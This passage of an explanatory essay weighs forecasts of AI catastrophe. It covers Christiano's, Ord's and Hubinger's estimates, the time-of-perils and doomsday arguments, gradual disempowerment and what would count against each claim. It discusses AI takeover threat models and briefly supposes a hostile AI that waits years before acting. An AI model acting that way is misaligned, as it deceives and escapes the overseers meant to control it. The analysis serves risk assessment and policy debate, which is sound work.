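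These results are a good reason to give less weight to the late arrival dates from superforecasters and more to those from people who work on AI. But eighteen months of unusually rapid progress may exaggerate the difference, because anyone who always predicts faster progress will score well in such a period. Forecasters who expect rapid progress have also made mistakes. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier.

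### Capabilities are not catastrophes

Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes. A forecaster who correctly predicted AI revenue and progress in mathematics has shown skill at estimating when advances will arrive, but not at estimating the risk of catastrophe once they do.

Faster progress can count slightly against a doom forecast. Someone who thought in 2022 that an AI able to win a mathematics olympiad would already be a serious danger to humanity should have become less worried when one arrived and did no great harm. People who expected danger only from much more capable systems should now expect it sooner, but they have no reason to change their estimate of the risk if such systems are built.

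Survival so far is also weak evidence about the risk. AI has not killed or disempowered humanity in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chance of surviving four years is 96% if the risk is a constant 1% a year, and 99.6% if it is 0.1%. Someone who initially thought these two risks equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of 51%. At 95% confidence, four years of survival rule out only constant risks above 53% a year.

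Even this overstates the evidence, because the feared risk isn't the same every year. Yudkowsky, Christiano and most others expect the danger to come from AI that doesn't exist yet, so they would have predicted four safe years too. Survival is also the only outcome people can look back on, since an extinction would leave no one to notice that the pessimists had been right.

If the predicted dates pass without catastrophe, that will be strong evidence against confident predictions of doom but only weak evidence against moderate ones. Suppose an observer gives equal credence to Christiano's 15% chance of catastrophe by late 2029 and a skeptic's 0.3%. If nothing happens by then, the observer should be about 54% confident in the skeptic's estimate. If the first forecast had been 95% instead of 15%, the observer should be 95% confident in the skeptic's.

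### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways of justifying such a number. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but AI has no comparable set of past catastrophes. An astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from the laws of physics, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgment, and no one can measure a forecaster's skill at judging rare events without precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments shouldn't treat such judgments as measurements.

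Bets on doom are too small and too much like loans to give a reliable probability. Bond prices can't isolate the risk of doom from other influences, and forecasting sites can't reward people for correctly predicting extinction. The record of past forecasts covers AI capabilities rather than catastrophes. A government that required companies to keep the risk of extinction below 1% would therefore have no way to check whether they had complied.

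In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani called AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they thought people and organizations would adapt slowly, and that this would largely determine how soon AI affects society. They took seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research but did not assume that superintelligence would follow. They also saw a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended tasks. They called for reforming institutions and making society more resilient to harm, policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

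One reply is that a government can't avoid judging the probability. If it spends nothing on preventing AI takeover, it is acting as if the risk were too small to be worth the cost, and refusing to write down a number makes that judgment harder to criticize.

A second reply is that some decisions don't need a precise number. Growiec and Prettner model a government that weighs the benefits of AI against the chance of extinction, and find that it should pay a lot to reduce the risk even if the probability is low. If it can't remove the risk entirely, it may prefer not to develop transformative AI. That preference depends partly on how they value extreme wealth. If people keep benefiting from more wealth without limit, a large enough gain can outweigh the risk of extinction, although the government would still pay a great deal for safety.

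A simple example shows when the size of the estimate matters. Suppose a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 100 years of the world's economic output, and a policy would remove a tenth of the risk. The policy is then worth its cost if

p × 0.1 × 100 > c,

where p is the probability of catastrophe and c is the cost in years of output. A policy that costs 0.1% of one year's output is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.01%. Both Christiano's 15% by late 2029 and the LEAP experts' 0.3% by 2030 are well above that, so people who accept either figure should support it. A policy that costs 10% of a year's output, as a long halt to AI development might, is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1%. Christiano's figure clears that threshold and the LEAP experts' figure doesn't.

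Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore matters most for expensive policies. Better security at AI companies, outside testing and plans for responding to accidents can be worth their cost even on a skeptic's estimate, as long as they reduce the risk. The decision on a worldwide ban or a long pause can depend on whether the probability is 0.3% or 15%, and no one can tell from bets, markets or past forecasts which figure is closer to the truth.

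## How near-term predictions differ from long-run arguments

Some of the best-known estimates of AI risk cover a century or more, and people often quote them alongside predictions for the next few years. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 10% chance that AI with goals unlike humanity's would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord said that AI had changed a great deal since the book, but the overall risk had not clearly gone up or down.

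Evan Hubinger's figure was also about 10%, but for a decade. If the risk is the same every year, a probability P over n years corresponds to a yearly probability of

1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

The table applies this to several estimates and shows what each would add up to if the yearly risk never changed.

| Estimate | Per year | Over 20 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in a century (Ord) | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
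| 10% in a decade (Hubinger's minimum) | 1% | 19% | 65% |
| 15% in three years (Christiano, September 2026) | 5.3% | 66% | 99.6% |
| Even odds in three years | 21% | 99% | Almost 100% |

The last row is included because some coverage attached a three-year deadline to Christiano's 50/50 estimate. With that deadline, the estimate implies a yearly risk about four times as high as his September figures do.

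Christiano's estimates rule out a constant yearly risk of takeover. If the risk stayed at 5.3% a year, the chance of takeover would reach 66% within twenty years, but he gave only about even odds with no deadline, even if developers go as fast as they can. His cumulative probability must eventually level off, as it did for forecasters A and B.

### Why Ord's risk comes early

Ord doesn't spread his 10% evenly over the century either, because most of it depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to take over. In the book, he started from what he took to be the general view of experts, that AI had a 50% chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. His total of 10% then implies a 20% risk if AI reaches that level.

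In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord later gave a median arrival date of 2038 for transformative AI. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred, which means about a 10% chance of arrival by early 2029 and a 90% chance by about 2126.

Combining the two estimates takes some guesswork because their milestones differ. If the conditional risk is still 20%, the risk over the century rises to 18%, and the risk by 2038 is 10%. If the century total is still 10%, the conditional risk drops to 11%, and the risk by 2038 is 5.6%. Spreading the 10% evenly would give only 1.3% by then. Ord's long-run estimate therefore becomes a near-term prediction when combined with his arrival dates, though a milder one than Christiano's.

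All of these figures are rough. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that each number in his book could easily be three times too high or too low, and suggests that even this is too confident. The post also points out that Ord never says exactly which disasters the 10% covers. He mentions deliberate misuse and "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future" as further dangers, but it isn't clear whether the 10% includes them.

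### The time of perils

Ord argues more broadly that humanity is living through a few unusually dangerous centuries. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book *The Precipice*, he says the risk from natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes must be small, because humanity has survived them for about 2,000 centuries. The chance of lasting that long would be about two in a billion if the risk were 1% per century, and 14% if it were 0.1%.

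Only survivors can make this calculation, which might bias it. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, Ord answered that other species typically last about 10,000 centuries, and gave 0.01% per century as his best guess for natural risk.

Ord thinks nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI have raised the risk far above that level. He put the total risk for the next hundred years at one in six, according to *Critical review of The Precipice*, an essay that challenges his claim that the present danger is unprecedented. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have a 16% chance of surviving another thousand years. Ord expects people either to reduce the risk or to succumb to it. He hopes for "existential security", a lasting state of low risk that would take decades of work on norms, treaties and institutions to reach.

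The **time of perils** hypothesis is the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. David Thorstad, who gave one of the lowest estimates in the review of Carlsmith's argument, thinks a popular case for reducing existential risk depends on it. The case, as Harris describes it in *Summary*, is that the future could be so valuable that making extinction slightly less likely would be by far the best use of limited resources, ahead of fighting poverty or disease. Thorstad argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of present risk can undermine this case, even though they seem to support it, because a species in great danger every century probably has a short future.

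He starts from a simple model by Ord and Tom Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the risk in every century is r. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

f × r × (v / r) = f × v.

The first two terms give the reduction in risk, and v / r is the expected value of the future if humanity survives the century. When r is higher, the policy removes more risk, but the expected future is shorter by the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one century.

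The result changes dramatically if the risk later falls. The table uses Ord's one in six as the present risk.

| How long the present risk lasts | Later risk per century | Value of removing all of this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Forever | 1 in 6 | 1 century |
| Ten centuries | 1 in 100 | 4 centuries |
| This century only | 1 in 100 | 17 centuries |
| Ten centuries | 1 in 10,000 | 324 centuries |
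| This century only | 1 in 10,000 | 1,667 centuries |

Reducing existential risk has enormous value only if the risk later falls steeply, and the value is largest if the fall comes soon. Thorstad sees no good evidence for such a fall. He also warns, according to *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, against confusing the risk in one period with the cumulative risk. If the risk is one in six per century, the chance of catastrophe within ten centuries is 84%, and removing all of the first century's risk only lowers it to 81%.

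One reply is that richer societies will spend more on safety. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which this spending eventually lowers the risk. But a commenter on Thorstad's post suggests that the result depends mostly on assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast enough. Anyone who doubts the time of perils hypothesis would doubt that assumption too.

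Another reply is that AI could end the dangerous period, as McAleese assumed in treating superintelligence as a step risk. Thorstad concludes only that the arguments that don't appeal to AI are too weak, which leaves this reply open. It is plausible if one AI, or a stable alliance, becomes strong enough to keep the peace, but much less convincing if many competing AIs each create new dangers.

This debate is about how much prevention is worth. It doesn't affect the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 or 2045, so someone could accept both Thorstad's model and Hubinger's 10%.

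### The doomsday argument

The **doomsday argument** also concludes that humanity will end early, but it uses no information about AI. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed it in the 1980s from birth rank, a person's position in the order of everyone ever born. About 100 billion people were born before those alive today.

Suppose that the total number of people who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that any given person is equally likely to have any birth rank. A particular rank near 100 billion then has a probability of one in 200 billion if the total is small and one in 200 trillion if it is large, so it is 1,000 times as likely if the total is small. Someone who initially gave the small total a 1% probability, or odds of 1 to 99, would now give it odds of 1,000 to 99, or about 91%.

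Even so, the end would not be near, because the next 100 billion people would take roughly 770 years to be born at about 130 million births a year. The end could come from AI, a war or an asteroid, or without a disaster if people had very few children or were succeeded by beings who no longer counted as human.

The argument can greatly increase the probability that someone already assigns to near-term extinction. A person who gives a 0.1% chance of extinction by 2045, and otherwise expects 200 trillion people ever to live, would have to raise the 0.1% to about 66% under the argument. But the 2045 date and the initial 0.1% would have to come from other evidence.

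Many philosophers reject this reasoning, often objecting that a person is more likely to exist if more people ever live. Weighting each possibility by its number of people gives the larger total a thousandfold advantage, which exactly cancels the effect of birth rank.

The result also depends on whether one counts births or years. In his version, the physicist J. Richard Gott assumes that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in humanity's history. Measuring that history in births gives about a 2.5% chance that humanity will end within twenty years, while measuring it in years, with 200,000 already past, gives 0.01%. Because these answers differ by a factor of 250, the method is a poor guide to the next two decades.

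### Slow routes to catastrophe

Most of the predictions discussed so far involve a fairly sudden event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this kind of catastrophe **decisive**, meaning that an extremely powerful AI abruptly destroys humanity or ruins its prospects. In an **accumulative** catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

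Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and governments monitor their citizens constantly. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

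Some object that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected. This explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but it doesn't show that the survivors could never recover. Ord says the Black Death may have killed at least a quarter of Europe's people and a tenth of the world's, which is the threshold forecasting panels use for catastrophe, yet European civilization didn't collapse.

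*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could slowly lose influence without a collapse. People influence the world by voting and choosing what to buy, and because economies and governments need their work. About 60% of US output goes to paying for labor, and consumers buy about 70% of output. If AI did nearly all work better and more cheaply, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

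Governments could change in a similar way. A state funded by taxes on AI companies depends less on its citizens, as some oil-rich states do, and automated police and soldiers might not refuse orders the way human ones sometimes do. Attempts to fix one problem can make another worse. For example, if the government replaced lost wages with payments, people would depend on it for their income while losing influence over it.

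People might become richer throughout this process while having less and less say over the future. That loss of influence would still count as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent. In a worse version, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer meet their basic needs. Either version could happen without any AI plotting against anyone, even if each did what its owner asked.

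### Whether slow routes need early arrival

Most of the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario don't require superintelligence, and some have already begun. The scenario has a date, but she describes the time axis in her diagram of the two routes as "purely illustrative". Gradual disempowerment requires more capable AI that can compete with people in almost every role, and then time for companies and governments to hand over those roles. If such AI arrived in 2040 and the handover took thirty years, humanity would lose control around 2070. Someone who expected this would have a high P(doom) without predicting a near-term catastrophe.

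The chance to prevent a slow decline could disappear long before the decline is complete. Kulveit and colleagues quote Nick Bostrom's 2002 point that early choices may determine whether such a decline happens, even if it takes a long time.

Predictions of gradual extinction can also have early dates. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, written in October 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a 35% chance that humanity would die out after losing control of one of the first AGI systems. He placed 28 percentage points of this before 2030. He gave a further 50% chance that people would gradually hand over control to AI after AGI exists, leading to extinction through pollution, resource exhaustion or war. He placed 40 points of this between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. Together, these estimates give at least a 68% chance that human extinction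 will have happened or become unavoidable by 2040.

A commenter on Critch's essay questioned whether the two routes are separate, since the technology required for a fast extinction within a decade would make the gradual route redundant. If AI could already defeat humanity in 2032, industry might not have time to displace people slowly. Critch avoids double-counting by making the 50% additional to the 35%, but both figures depend on AGI arriving early, and nearly all of his dates would be wrong if it arrived in 2060.

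Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the slow scenarios leave out most of the opposition they would provoke. Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes how one harm worsens the next but pays little attention to reactions that could slow or reverse the process. People losing their jobs and political influence would probably organize against it. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of superintelligence could cause sudden social upheaval, possibly including major conflict, before any such AI exists.

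Kulveit and colleagues answer part of Jedlička's objection in advance. They argue that companies and countries that resist AI may lose out to those that embrace it, so people could see the danger clearly and still fail to stop it. Competition does make it hard for any one country to hold back, but if the process takes thirty years, its opponents have several elections and many chances to negotiate treaties. Jedlička's objection is therefore much stronger against a decline that takes generations than against the one Critch describes, which happens within about a decade.

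### What would count against each claim

Near-term predictions are easier to test than long-run arguments, because their dates come sooner and they depend on developments that people can already measure.

| Claim | What would count against it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's 15% chance of catastrophic loss of control | AI research fails to accelerate, or highly capable AI proves easy to control | By late 2029 |
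| Hubinger's 10% or more | The same, over a longer period | By 2036 |
| Ord's 10% for a century | Strong evidence that people can reliably control powerful AI | Possibly decades from now |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI can do most work, but people keep their income and political influence | Years or decades after such AI arrives |
| Time of perils | Each new technology brings dangers as large as the last | Over centuries |
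| Doomsday argument | A flaw in the reasoning, or the birth of trillions more people | At any time, or after thousands of years |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest detecting gradual disempowerment early by tracking labor's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money AI spends without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. Labor's share of the US economy has stayed near 60% for over a century, but this is little evidence against the theory because AI can't yet do most jobs. If the share stayed there for years after AI could do them, that would be good evidence against it.

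### After a missed deadline

When a predicted date passes without the event, the forecaster should give more probability to the remaining dates. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord uses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 to calculate the probability that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive in each US presidential term. If it has not arrived by the end of the current term, the other probabilities must be divided by 0.72 so that they still add up to 100%.

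| When the AI arrives | Kokotajlo's probability | If it has not arrived by January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Current presidential term | 28% | 0% |
| Next term | 35% | 49% |
| The term after that | 13% | 18% |
| Later | 24% | 33% |

Arrival in the next term becomes more likely, even though the wait has already been longer than many people expected. This increase follows directly from the original forecast, in which the current term was never the most likely one, although it looks like an excuse.

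Outsiders also need to consider whether the forecaster's whole approach is wrong. A missed prediction should make them trust that approach less, especially if the forecast was confident. The reason for the delay matters too. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview, Ord suggests that if extremely powerful AI has not arrived by the early or mid-2030s, improvements to current methods may not be enough to produce it. In that case, it could be reasonable to move the forecast decades later.

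When a predicted date passes without catastrophe, people learn about the conditional risk (the chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives) only if powerful AI has arrived. Suppose an observer gives equal credence to a 50% conditional risk and a 5% one, and thinks any catastrophe would come within three years of arrival. If powerful AI arrives in 2028 and nothing has gone badly wrong by 2031, the observer's confidence in the higher estimate should fall from 50% to about 34%, whereas it should not change if powerful AI hasn't arrived. The drop to 34% is too large if a hostile AI might wait more than three years before acting.

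A warning can also lead to precautions that make its prediction less accurate. If governments respond to Christiano's lecture with strict controls and nobody loses control of AI by 2029, his estimate of even odds won't have been tested, because it applied only if developers went as fast as they could. Anyone whose prediction failed could make a similar defense, so it should count only when there is independent evidence that the precautions stopped something dangerous.

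A claim about a whole century is much harder to discredit by waiting than a near-term prediction. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, an observer who began with equal confidence in a 10% estimate and a 1% estimate would be only 50.5% confident in the 1% estimate after twenty safe years. The century estimate is therefore safer for the forecaster's reputation, but less useful to anyone deciding what to do now.

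Ord worries about the effect of people remembering only a single year. Many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, so he expects some readers to dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes without incident. He writes that most people treat a named year as the moment they may "start complaining the predicted event hasn't happened yet".

### What each claim implies for action

Someone who expects a serious danger within three years should favor measures that work quickly, such as better security at AI companies, emergency plans and limits on the riskiest research. If the danger is more likely to come in the 2040s or later, there is time to train researchers, found institutions and negotiate treaties. Ord thinks governments and the safety community should do both, with different people working on different time scales. Powerful AI might arrive before a five-year project is finished,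 which could halve the project's expected value. But if the project would otherwise achieve ten times as much as a quick one, it is still worth five times as much.

The right response depends on the type of catastrophe as well as its date. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of agencies that monitor different parts of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Requiring human oversight and taxing AI companies could slow gradual disempowerment, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. Training each AI to obey its owner would not be enough, because the process they describe could happen even if every AI obeyed.

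Long-run arguments often depend on the interests of people who may live thousands or millions of years from now. The New York Review of Books, reviewing Ord's book, objected that giving those people full weight could make the living "moral slaves" to the future. A near-term prediction doesn't need that premise, because most of the potential victims are already alive. Ord says in the July interview that even without counting future generations, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War.

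Caring only about people alive today doesn't always favor caution. If AI could cure their diseases, they would lose the most from a long delay, which is why Bostrom's simplest model favored launching superintelligence despite an enormous risk. But someone who puts no value on distant generations could still find a 10% chance of extinction within a decade intolerable if they expect much smaller benefits than Bostrom assumed, or object to a few companies risking everyone's lives.
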